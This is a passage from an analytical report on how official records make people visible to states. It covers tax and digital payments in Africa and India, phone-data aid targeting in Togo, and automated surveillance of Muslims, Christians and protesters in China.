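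Several state governments sued. On 3 March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not consulted the states, and kept the old notes valid until the end of the year. Ten days after the ruling, the central bank told commercial banks to comply. In November the court extended the notes' validity indefinitely, and by the end of 2023 Nigerians held more cash than before the redesign. Traders had suffered because they could rely on neither notes nor transfers. Very little of the harm came from officials learning more about their sales.

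### Digital payment without a cash shortage

Governments can also promote digital payment without withdrawing banknotes. In principle this isolates the effect of visibility, although a digital payment reveals a trader's sales to the state only if its record identifies it as a sale and the tax office can obtain that record.

Eswatini's reform met neither condition. In 2021 its tax office stopped handling cash, so people had to pay their taxes digitally, but customers could still pay for goods however they liked. *Cashless tax systems* (Santoro, Masuku and Magongo, 2026) found that the amount of tax paid rose by about 17 per cent on average. Companies paid more but became less likely to pay exactly what they owed, while individuals became more likely to pay in full. Taxpayers who switched to digital payment voluntarily before the rule had cut their late payments by 19 to 20 percentage points.

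The gain from the compulsory switch is uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, Santoro put it at about 2 per cent. Taxpayers were not randomly assigned to the reform, so both estimates depend on comparing groups that it affected to different degrees. The tax office received no new information about sales, so any gain must have come from something else, such as easier payment or fewer chances for money to go missing at the counter.

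Rwanda is a better test because the digital payments there were for goods. *Digital Merchant Payments as a Medium of Tax Compliance* (Megersa, Bernad and colleagues, 2023) found that merchants who adopted them briefly reported more sales and more purchases for VAT, but their final VAT bill did not change. Megersa and colleagues suspect that merchants offset the visible sales with larger deductions, and they recommend giving the tax office access to mobile-money data.

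Das and colleagues review research from Latin America, where policies to change how customers pay have also had mixed results. Uruguay gave people an incentive to pay by card, but this had no effect on the tax that firms paid. Mexico taxed cash, but this failed to increase electronic payment. When Mexico distributed debit cards, small firms did become more formal, but the researcher could not tell whether the cause was the payment records or the firms' higher profits.

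In much of Africa, digital payment is still too rare for tax offices to rely on. *Tax Implications of Cashless Payments* (Rossel and Santoro, 2026), a survey of about 6,000 formal businesses in Burkina Faso, Ghana, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, found that cash still dominated. Businesses whose owners understood finance better, or that already bought and sold through digital networks, used cashless payment more. The link between cashless payment and owners' attitudes to tax varied widely between countries. These correlations do not show that going cashless changes owners' attitudes, and the survey left out unregistered traders. In a summary of the work, Rossel and Santoro add that governments will collect more tax only if payment companies share data with tax offices and fees do not deter users. Many African governments have also taxed mobile-money transfers, which gives traders a reason to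 prefer cash even if they have nothing to hide.

Two experiments in rural Tanzania bear more directly on the fear of being seen. They involved a telephone directory of small businesses, a simpler form of visibility than a payment record. When researchers first tried to compile such a directory in 2014, about 30 per cent of the 2,100 firms they approached refused to be listed, most often citing fear of the tax authorities. Dillon and Rudder (2026), in *Tax Exposure and Digital Exchange at the Edges of the Formal Economy*, tested how strong that fear was.

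They selected 600 firms and asked each owner the highest price, between about $0.10 and $2, they would pay for a listing. A randomly drawn price then decided whether the owner bought one, which gave owners a reason to answer truthfully. Before owners named a price, interviewers told some of them, chosen at random, that the researchers could not stop the Tanzania Revenue Authority from looking at the directory. On average, these owners offered slightly less than the others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This result did not vary significantly with owners' use of mobile money.

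In the second experiment, Dillon and Rudder gave a random selection of about 3,300 households a paper or digital directory and later asked whether they had received tax invoices for their purchases. Access to the directory made no significant difference, so it does not seem to have shifted much business away from informal sellers. But some of these results rest on fewer than 80 purchases, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

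Dillon and Rudder take their results to suggest that exposure to the tax office does not substantially deter small firms from using digital information services. That may be too optimistic for payments. The 600 firms had all taken part in the researchers' business census, which the owners most afraid of officials may have avoided. Owners in the comparison group could also have guessed that tax officials can read a public directory. And a directory shows the tax office a trader's name and telephone number, but not how much she might owe. The Karnataka vendors who returned to cash in 2025, by contrast, did so after the tax office there had added up their sales.

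## Aid, credit and exclusion for people on record

A vendor who goes back to cash also stops adding to the written evidence that she runs a business, and she may need that evidence in a crisis. During India's lockdown in April 2020, most street vendors in Delhi could not work and their earnings fell by nearly 90 per cent, according to a WIEGO study cited in IMPRI's *From Relief to Reform to Resilience*. Most relief measures did not reach them because the state did not formally recognise them.

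The strongest argument for legibility is that a state cannot pay, insure or protect people it cannot find. Most rich countries use recent records of household income to decide who needs help. Where work is mostly informal, governments usually have no such records. Without them, a fruit vendor avoids a tax bill, but the government also cannot tell when she has run out of money.

### How Togo chose whom to pay

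Togo's government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, after lockdown orders had stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households and no time to build one, but it had a voter registry, updated in late 2019, in which 3.6 million adults had stated where they lived and what work they did.

Togo's government paid people in and around the capital, Lomé, who had told the state that they worked in an informal occupation, such as hairdressing or taxi driving. Applicants dialled in from any mobile phone and entered their voter number. Women received about $22.50 a month and men $20, through mobile money. The government paid roughly 510,000 people this way.

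Later that year the government and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, extended Novissi to the countryside. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed for this phase:

1. Map: The researchers took published estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. A model had produced these from satellite images after training on household surveys in neighbouring countries. The researchers averaged the squares within each canton, the smallest administrative unit, and the programme covered the poorest 100 of 397 cantons.
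2. Survey: In September 2020, interviewers telephoned people who seemed to live in those cantons. From 8,915 people's answers about their households and possessions, a formula estimated how much each person consumed a day.
3. Train: The two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile-money payments, but not the content of any message. The researchers turned each person's records into about a thousand measures, and a machine-learning program searched for combinations that went with low consumption. The places people called from mattered a great deal, as did calls at night.
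4. Score: The researchers applied the trained model to all the other subscribers, which gave each an estimated daily consumption.
5. Apply: People dialled in with a voter number, as in Lomé. They qualified if they had registered to vote in one of the 100 cantons and their score was below about $1.25 a day. The budget set that limit, since it could cover only 29 per cent of those who registered.
6. Pay: Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months.

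No official had to visit a village or judge an applicant. But the scores were rough, with a correlation of only 0.41 between the model's estimates and the survey's.

### How many of the poorest it missed

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues compared this method with others by simulating which people each would have chosen, both in the 100 cantons and in a hypothetical national programme. They counted how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method left out, which they call errors of exclusion.

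| Way of choosing recipients | Poorest people missed, 100 cantons (%) | Poorest people missed, nationwide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53 | 50 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61 | 55 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68 | 60 |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78 | 76 |
| Farm workers first | 59 | 48 |
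| Random choice | 70 | 71 |
| Formula based on a household survey | Not tested | 37 |

In the 100 cantons, the phone method did better than any other method available to the government, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. Choosing informal workers did worse than a lottery, presumably because it favoured tailors and taxi drivers over farmers, who were the poorest group. Nationwide, putting farm workers first did slightly better than using phone records. The household formula did best, but Togo had no register containing the household data it needed, and the researchers had fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, which overstates its accuracy.

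In the figures for the 100 cantons, "poorest" means poorest according to a formula that explains only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption, because the interviewers could not measure consumption by telephone. The 53 per cent also leaves out people without a phone, who could not have applied.

In an earlier national survey, 71 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women in rural Togo owned a mobile phone. Applicants could share a handset, but each needed a SIM card. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues checked the scores for bias and found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men. That is reassuring about the model, but the check covered only households with a phone in use, and most rural women had no phone of their own.

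Other people dropped out during the process. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The model identified 61 per cent of the poorest people who registered. If the poorest registered at the same rate as everyone else, the programme reached fewer than one in five of them (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61 is about 0.18). Up to 27 per cent of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent use, for which the model had no score. Some applicants had probably bought a card to apply.

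### What later studies added

J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* describes a randomised trial among 49,083 people who qualified for the rural payments. About 27,700 received them at once and the rest several months later. The payments were small and had small benefits, raising food security by 0.064 standard deviations and mental health by 0.072.

The trial also found that phone records could not reliably show that recipients were better off. Records that help to rank people by poverty may therefore miss a change in one person's fortunes, such as a trader losing her business. The records also go out of date. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues found that using a model and phone records about 18 months old would have cancelled most of the method's advantage over choosing recipients by place.

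Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone records in Afghanistan identified the very poorest households almost as accurately as survey measures of consumption and wealth. The gap in accuracy was much wider in Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods in the south of the country, where GiveDirectly was giving about $300 each to 22,000 households and aimed to reach the poorest 21 per cent.

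| Method | Share of the poorest households found (%) |
|---|---|
| Formula based on a household survey | 52 |
| Phone records with machine learning | 32 |
| Meeting of 12 to 25 neighbours | 26 |
| Random choice | 21 |

The neighbours may not have been trying to find the households that consumed least. They were more likely than the phone model or the survey formula to select widows and widowers, who can struggle for reasons that a phone bill does not reflect. The phone model tended to select households with few social connections.

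Phone records can still be the better choice because they are cheap. Suppose a charity has $1 million and must screen 100,000 households. If a survey costs $5 a household, screening takes half the budget, and 52 per cent of the remaining $500,000, or $260,000, reaches the poorest. If phone records cost 10 cents a household, $990,000 remains, and 32 per cent of it, or about $317,000, reaches the poorest. With a budget of $10 million, the survey would get more to the poorest, $4.9 million compared with $3.2 million. These costs are invented, but Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues reached the same conclusion with measured ones. They estimate that phone records would be the best method for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

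Togo has since turned to more conventional records. For the national cash transfers it began in December 2025, a government agency picked households from census data and confirmed them through checks in more than 1,700 villages, according to Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025). That fits Aiken, Bellue and colleagues' recommendation to use phone data mainly in crises and where other data are missing or old. The country is also issuing biometric identity numbers, and more than six million people had one by the end of 2025 (Togo First's *Togo expands biometric identification drive to Plateaux Region* (2026)).

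### Loans for India's street vendors

In 2020 India responded to the vendors' hardship with a loan scheme called PM SVANidhi. A vendor can borrow 15,000 rupees without collateral, then 25,000 after repaying that, and then 50,000. The government subsidises the interest and pays up to 1,600 rupees in cashback to vendors who use digital payments. By May 2026 the scheme had 7.55 million borrowers, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (*PM SVANidhi*, 2026). For about 95 per cent of those surveyed, it was their first loan from a formal lender.

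The evidence on incomes is weaker than the government suggests. Outlook Money's *PM SVANidhi Expands Beyond Urban Areas* describes two surveys by the Indian School of Business, each of more than 5,000 borrowers. Average business income rose by around 20 per cent between the 2023 survey and the 2025 one, or less than 10 per cent a year. The government describes this as an average annual increase of nearly 20 per cent.

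Both surveys covered only borrowers, so they cannot show how much of the rise was due to the loans. Vendors who never borrowed may also have earned more as prices rose and customers returned after the pandemic. *Phenomenal Impact of PM SVANidhi Scheme on Street Vendors*, a summary on the prime minister's website (narendramodi.in) of research by the State Bank of India, reports a 50 per cent rise in borrowers' average consumption. If the bank measured this from account records, part of the rise may only reflect vendors paying by phone for things they used to buy with cash.

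Being on record did connect many vendors to other help. According to the Press Information Bureau, officials have profiled more than five million borrowers' families and approved 15.2 million benefits for them under eight national welfare schemes. Some of those benefits may not have been paid, but a vendor whom no office had listed would have been very unlikely to be approved for one.

Borrowers probably gained little protection from eviction. A loan shows that the government accepts someone as a vendor, but it gives her no right to a place on the pavement. For that she needs a certificate of vending, which city governments issue under a 2014 law. Cities have issued the certificates unevenly and many still clear vendors from the streets, according to Ajmal IAS Academy, a coaching school for civil-service candidates. This is thin evidence, and a proper test would compare evictions of borrowers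 with those of similar vendors who had no loan. But the academy's description fits Holland's account, in which a vendor's safety depends on the mayor.

### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

People whom Novissi missed went without a payment they had never received before, whereas a new identity check in the Indian state of Jharkhand cut off food that people were already receiving.

India's largest welfare programme provides subsidised food through ration shops. Some shopkeepers record fake sales and sell the grain elsewhere at the market price. Jharkhand's government tried to stop this by making customers prove who they were, usually with a fingerprint. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the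 reforms.

A 2020 working-paper version of the study separates the effects of two changes. The state introduced the fingerprint check in randomly chosen areas first, in an experiment covering 15 million recipients. The check alone did not reduce theft. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and people who had not already linked an identity number to their ration card received 10 per cent less in value.

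Officials then began using the records of these checks to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and deducted that amount from its deliveries. Theft fell sharply, but so did the rations that households received. If a shopkeeper had already sold the missing grain, the smaller delivery left too little for his customers. The evidence on this change is weaker because the state did not introduce it at random.

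Official savings figures can hide such losses. Suppose a village has 1,000 names on its ration list, 100 of them fake. A fingerprint check stops all 100 fake claims but also fails for 5 per cent of the 900 real people. The government now hands out 145 fewer rations and may report all of them as savings, although 45 belonged to people entitled to them.

### Who decides what a record is for

A record helps a poor person if the office that holds it has to give her something, and if she can still get that help when the record is missing or wrong. Novissi met the first condition but did little for a woman without a SIM card. Jharkhand's recipients had a right to food, but many lost it, at least for a time, when the state made that right depend on a machine.

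The first condition can also change without the person doing anything. Togolese people who stated their occupation when they registered to vote in 2019 could not have known that the answer would bring them money a few months later. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) explains that mobile-money records in Togo include both parties' balances and whether a payment was a purchase from a registered merchant. Researchers used such records to find people poor enough for aid, but a tax office could use them to add up a shopkeeper's takings. Strictly enforced purpose limitation would prevent that, but it might also have kept the government from using the voter registry to pay hairdressers in Lomé.

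PM SVANidhi has produced a far larger set of records. By May 2026 its borrowers had made 8.41 billion digital transactions worth nearly 9 trillion rupees, an average of about 1,070 rupees each. That is much more than most people spend at a fruit cart, so the total probably includes payments to wholesalers and perhaps transfers between relatives. If all of it were counted as sales, a lender might offer a vendor too large a loan and a tax office would overtax her. A vendor in Karnataka could have received cashback from one part of the government for the same digital payments that another part used as evidence for a tax notice.

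## Automated surveillance of religious minorities

In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, police combined everyday records of electricity use and petrol purchases with data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out people they thought might be disloyal. They treated much ordinary Muslim practice as a sign of disloyalty. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims lived in the region. Most of the detailed evidence dates from 2017 to 2019, because it comes from leaked files and one copy of a police app.

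### Village teams and a database

At first the surveillance depended mainly on people. In February 2014 Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary began sending 200,000 officials into villages to live and eat with residents and gather information about them. In May the government launched its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) reports that by the end of the year the region had issued a list of 75 signs of religious extremism and encouraged citizens to report anyone who showed them. Chen Quanguo, who had run similar village teams in Tibet, took over as party secretary in August 2016. He recruited police and built checkpoints, and mass internment began around April 2017.

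The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined the records. The fullest account of it is *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch study of the app that officials used to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and a Berlin security company reverse engineered it. They had no password, so they could see what officials were supposed to look for but not how often the app raised an alert. The workings of the central system remained largely unknown.

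Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones supplied data on people's movements. Drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, so the platform could detect when the buyer was not the car's registered owner. Officials entered other details during home visits and street checks, including height, blood type, bank account, relatives and religious status. A national identity number linked all this data to one person.

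The app flagged some religious acts, such as donating to a mosque and preaching the Quran without permission, but most of the behavior it flagged was not openly religious. Examples included going abroad "for too long", using WhatsApp, and "not socializing with neighbors". The rules that Human Rights Watch could see were mostly simple conditions, such as an instruction to investigate if a car's driver was not its owner.

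If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, the platform sent an official the dates and the meter reading. The official visited, chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, building work or "no explanation", and stated whether the police should investigate further. At a checkpoint, officers could receive an alert to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. Officials decided whom to send to a "political education" camp, apparently without approval from a court or prosecutor.

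The platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017, according to a leaked bulletin available in Inkyfada's translation, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019).

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64 |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23 |
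| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9 |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3 |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2 |

Two-thirds of the people flagged were detained. In the bulletin, the authorities also complained that some of those flagged had moved away, died, or had phones registered in other people's names, and ordered officials to pursue these cases harder. Zenz warns that internments were near their peak that month, so the share detained was probably lower at other times.

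### Reasons for detention

Another leaked file, the Karakax List, records how officials in one county decided whether to release 311 people from the camps. It names 484 people whom the authorities had interned at some point, including relatives of the 311, and gives a reason for all but 12. Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, sorted the reasons into overlapping categories. Having more children than the law allowed was the most common, followed by being "untrustworthy", a label given to 116 people, often for little more than being young. Religion came third and links abroad fourth. A notification from the platform was less common than any of these.

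The religious reasons for internment included having once worn a veil or grown a beard, and marrying in an Islamic ceremony. Human Rights Watch's *More Evidence of China's Horrific Abuses in Xinjiang* (2020) quotes one entry that reads "He prayed after each meal". Religion ranked third among the reasons for internment, but officials also considered it when deciding on release, even for people interned for other reasons. They described how often each person prayed, whether they fasted during Ramadan, and their "religious inheritance circle", meaning who had taught them about Islam.

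The list is not a representative sample, because all 311 people it profiles had relatives who had gone abroad and not returned. It does seem genuine, because Zenz matched 337 of the people it names with identity records from other sources, and a forger could hardly have guessed those details.

A list from Aksu, another prefecture, covers more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had apparently flagged. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found that officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason in about 10 per cent of cases, and did not allege that any of these people had committed or plotted violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of something a relative had done. One woman was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister.

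### Eleven million phone searches

Police in Urumqi, the regional capital, also made residents install an app that searched their phones for forbidden files. It computed a short identifying code from each file's contents and compared it with the codes of about 50,000 files on a police list. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed leaked results covering nine months of 2017 and 2018. In nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, the app found listed files on about 1,400 of them.

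| Type of material | Share of the 1,000 or so files found (%) | Share of the 1,400 phones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary religious material | 57 | 12 |
| Violent or gruesome content | Nearly 9 | Nearly 42 |
| Calls for violence | 4 | 4 |
| Not identifiable | 28 | 48 |

More than half of the files found were ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran, but only about 170 phones contained any. The Quran has 114 chapters, so one person with a recording of each could account for a tenth of all the files found. Many more phones, about 590, held violent or gruesome material, including some about crimes by members of the Islamic State.

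How often the flags were wrong depends on what counts as an error. The app probably made very few matching errors, because two different files almost never produce the same code by accident. The problem was the list, which included wedding songs and a television travel show. If a flag was right only when the phone held a call for violence, at least 4 per cent of the flags were right, and the figure could be as high as 52 per cent if all the phones with unidentified files also held such calls. Even the owners of phones that held these calls may have done nothing violent, and the leaked data do not show what happened to them.

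Surprisingly few phones in a city with many Muslims held listed religious files. The app could find only exact copies, so it would have missed a different recording of the same chapter. Some owners had probably also deleted religious material before the search. In interviews with Human Rights Watch, former residents said people were afraid because nobody had told them what was illegal.

### The government's case

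The Chinese government said it was fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang had suffered violence, including a bombing at an Urumqi market in 2014. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region over five years. When ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published the June 2017 bulletin and other leaked documents, the government called them "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said there were no detention camps, only training centres meant to prevent terrorism.

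The officials' notes are hard to reconcile with the purpose of preventing violence, even though a system with that purpose would inevitably investigate some people who had never hurt anyone. In one note, an official wrote that a detainee "does not have [any] extreme religious thinking", and in others officials cited a passport application by someone who never travelled. The app did direct officials to look for violent videos and relatives of suicide bombers, but most of what it flagged had no clear connection to terrorism. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2022 the UN human rights office found that abuses in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

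### How much of it was automatic

Machines did much of the recording and identifying of people in Xinjiang, but officials and informants contributed to all five steps from activity to penalty.

| Step | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Cameras, meters and checkpoints | Home visits and neighbours' reports |
| Identify | Identity cards, phone codes and face recognition | Questions about borrowed phones and documents |
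| Compare | If-then rules and matching of phone files | Evening meetings to discuss each family |
| Decide | Alerts and recommendations | Choice of whom to intern |
| Act | Alarms at checkpoints | Arrests, guard duty and follow-up visits |

Village teams gave the platform details that no sensor could supply, such as whether a family prayed at mealtimes. The platform flagged people, and the teams went back to investigate them. In some districts, each team member was responsible for 40 households. Zenz cites a village of 154 households where visits and notifications from higher authorities raised the number of people in re-education from 6 to 21 within months.

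The work exhausted the officials. One told Human Rights Watch that his colleagues could not have finished their checks if they had taken them seriously. When the platform lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they reported that all was well. The same official said that quotas had earlier led them to arrest drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and accuse them of extremism. A false flag could therefore lead to a harmless report or detention in a camp, depending on what the official's superiors wanted at the time.

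The platform may have mattered more after people left the camps, because officials could not have followed every former detainee, but a checkpoint could recognise each one with little effort. Nearly three-quarters of the 311 people in the Karakax List eventually had a verdict in favour of release, often into a supervised factory job. One man freed from a police detention centre moved around normally for a week, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him to stay away from public places.

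Other offices also used the data to screen applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, so a record of someone's prayers could affect whether they received help. No rule limited the data to the purpose for which it was collected.

### Approved churches and a booking app

Elsewhere in China, many believers worship legally at government-approved sites, where surveillance is usually less severe. In 2019 Nardi, an analyst at the bipartisan US Commission on International Religious Freedom (USCIRF), reported that the authorities had installed cameras inside and outside houses of worship to identify attendees. A Christian campaigner quoted in International Christian Concern's *China Named Global Puppet Master of Religious Persecution* (2026) described face-recognition cameras on church walls and pulpits. Neither account establishes how many churches have such cameras or how often anyone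 looks at the images.

A person or program must identify the faces a camera records. In Henan, a province with one of China's largest Christian populations, officials made worshippers identify themselves. Under rules reported in March 2023, anyone who wanted to attend a church, mosque or Buddhist temple had to reserve a place through an app called Smart Religion. *Henan Christians Must Register to Attend Church Services* (Lee, 2023) reports that users could not search for words such as "mosque" or "Christianity" and had to find the building by its street or district. They then gave their name, telephone and identity numbers, address, occupation and date of birth, and showed a reservation code at the door.

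The app was in use in only some parts of the province, according to ChinaAid's *"Smart Religion" app* (2023). Officials promised that staff would help elderly people who could not use it. Local Christians told ChinaAid, which campaigns against religious persecution in China, that the procedure was tiresome and had reduced attendance, but the group gave no figures. Churches were still checking temperatures and keeping worshippers apart, so the pandemic may explain part of any fall. Some people may have objected to the form more than to the surveillance.

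Surveillance in Tibet appears to rely more on people than on algorithms. Chen Quanguo began sending 100,000 officials into Tibetan villages in November 2011, more than two years before similar visits began in Xinjiang. Police have also searched Tibetans' phones, apparently by swiping through the contents by hand. Nardi reported that Chinese face-recognition systems could supposedly distinguish Tibetans and Uyghurs from other ethnic groups. If they can, a camera outside a temple could be used to single out Tibetan visitors without identifying them by name.

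According to a January 2020 purchasing document that Human Rights Watch found, the company behind Xinjiang's platform built a system of the same name for nearly $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not establish how officials used the system.

### Recent evidence and a case in Canberra

Changes in the law can make existing cameras more dangerous. In May 2026, USCIRF's *China Codifies and Escalates Its Policy on the "Sinicization of Religion"* reported that a series of new laws had extended the Communist Party's drive to bring religion under its control, with worsening effects for Uyghur Muslims and Tibetan Buddhists. Once a practice becomes illegal, officials can use years of stored footage as evidence, much as officials in Karakax used as evidence beards that men had shaved off long before.

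Automated surveillance of religious minorities extends beyond China. Human Rights Without Frontiers' *2026 Annual Report of the United States Commission on International Religious Freedom*, a summary of USCIRF's findings, describes governments' growing use of face recognition, online monitoring and databases to track religious activity. International Christian Concern says that China has shared surveillance technology with Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia. These transfers do not prove that the recipients use the technology to monitor worshippers, however, and no leaked files from these countries are as detailed as those from Xinjiang.

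In the clearest recent case abroad, Australian authorities arrested someone in August 2025 on suspicion of spying on a Buddhist community in Canberra for a Chinese public security bureau, according to Khabarhub (2026), a Nepali news site. China's cameras do not cover Canberra, so Chinese police who wanted to know who attended a temple there would still have needed an informant or access to someone's phone.

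### Why worship is easy to detect

Many religions require people to gather at the same place and time every week, which makes them easier to find than people who meet irregularly. In an invented town of 100,000 adults, 1,000 belong to a banned congregation that meets every Friday at one address. Members attend 80 per cent of the time and carry their phones. Fifty outsiders live next door and are always nearby. Each of the other 98,950 people has a 5 per cent chance of passing near the address during any given meeting. An analyst with location data flags phones as follows:

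| Rule for flagging a phone | Members flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby on one Friday | 800 | 4,998 | 14 |
| Nearby on two Fridays out of two | 640 | 297 | 68 |
| Nearby on at least three Fridays out of four | 819 | 98 | 89 |

Phone data from one Friday are nearly useless for identifying a congregation, because most of the phones belong to passers-by. After a month, the analyst has found four-fifths of the congregation, and about half of the people wrongly identified as members are neighbours. The analyst needs no camera, informant or sophisticated software. An ordinary house front, which helped Amsterdam's Catholics worship without causing public offence, would not change the result.

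Other records can reveal religion without a meeting. A shopper who never buys pork or alcohol may be Muslim, or may simply dislike both. The guess becomes stronger if she also stops buying lunch during Ramadan, sends money to a mosque and books a flight to Saudi Arabia in the pilgrimage season. Each transaction is innocent and appears in a different company's records, so somebody has to combine the records to make the inference. In Karakax County, officials wanted to know how devout each person was, and they found out mostly by asking. They hardly needed to work out who was Muslim, because almost everyone there is Uyghur.

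Worshippers can leave their phones at home or meet on different days, but surveillance can detect these precautions too. The Aksu List includes people whom officials detained for going "off grid", for example by repeatedly switching off their phones. A Uyghur who stopped using a phone could therefore attract more police attention, unlike a vendor who becomes less visible to the tax office by going back to cash.

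### Whether people stopped worshipping

People in Xinjiang probably gave up some visible religious practice, but surveillance was only one possible cause. The government also restricted veils and "abnormal" beards, interned many believers and had app stores remove a popular Quran app. Some people in the Karakax List had stopped wearing veils by 2014, before the platform existed. Mosque attendance could also fall because police had detained the congregation, rather than because people stayed away out of fear.

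The evidence of a chilling effect on conversation is better. Many former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they had avoided saying anything substantial to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. People who left may have been more fearful than those who stayed, but the interviewees described the same caution in different places and families.

Officials were still recording prayer at home in people's files, so some of it evidently continued. Many Muslims have always prayed at home, so these records do not show that worshippers had moved there from the mosque. In Henan, Christians who disliked the booking app might have stopped worshipping, joined an unregistered house church or prayed alone. Attendance at the approved church would fall equally in all three cases.

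Surveys can't easily show whether monitoring reduces religious practice, because monitoring also affects how people answer. Suppose 40 per cent of a town prays daily and a fifth of these people deny it to interviewers. A survey would find that 32 per cent pray. The police then install cameras, and the same people keep praying but three-fifths of them now deny it. The next survey would find 16 per cent, as if the cameras had halved religious practice. The result would also be 16 per cent if the police had frightened half of the worshippers into stopping and a fifth of the rest still denied praying.

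Official files have the opposite bias when officials must meet quotas. If the police record a drunkard who has never prayed as an extremist, the files overcount religious people. They also miss a devout villager whose visitor was too tired to ask questions.

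## Automated surveillance of protest

Protest is easier to count than prayer because protesters want to be noticed. But fewer protests can mean either that people are content or that they are just as angry but complain only at home.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure how surveillance affects protest. They asked whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether unrest then declines.

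### Face recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They matched these events with nearly three million government contracts and picked out the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

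They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the recruits had desk jobs.

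It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. The police bought most where unrest was worst, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather, which affects whether people gather but which no police department controls. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped to predict whether a prefecture had some too. A statistical program chose the best predictors from combinations of 18 weather measures. The researchers could then ask whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police had more face recognition:

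unrest = *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × weather + *b*₃ × (AI × weather) + controls

Here "AI" is the stock of face-recognition contracts that local security agencies had built up by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The controls allow for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes across the whole country. Beraja and colleagues estimated *b*₁ at −0.008, *b*₂ at 0.918 and *b*₃ at −0.227. The table applies these estimates, with all variables in standard deviations from the average.

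| Police stock of face recognition | Unrest in average weather | Unrest when weather favours it by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | +0.92 |
| One standard deviation above average | −0.01 | +0.68 |

Extra face recognition reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was more than half, though cameras alone had no clear effect. Face recognition that banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no significant difference, so the result is probably not just due to some cities being richer or more modern. In average weather, extra face recognition changed almost nothing, so it seems to have reduced surges of unrest without lowering the usual level much.

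Unlike the weather, purchases of face recognition were under human control. A police department that buys the software may also recruit informants, and the software's estimated effect would then include theirs. Beraja and colleagues checked two rival explanations, police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion, and neither accounted for the result. They also argue that censors have mostly allowed news of local unrest, and they found similar effects for protests and for milder demands.

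A database of news reports cannot show why people stayed at home. Some may have been too frightened to protest, and others may have complained in private chats instead. If protesters went to a neighbouring prefecture with fewer cameras, unrest would fall in one place and rise in the other, and comparing prefectures would exaggerate the effect of face recognition even though the national total had not changed. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the technology suppressed visible local unrest, but it has little bearing on how many people were discontented. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

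### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

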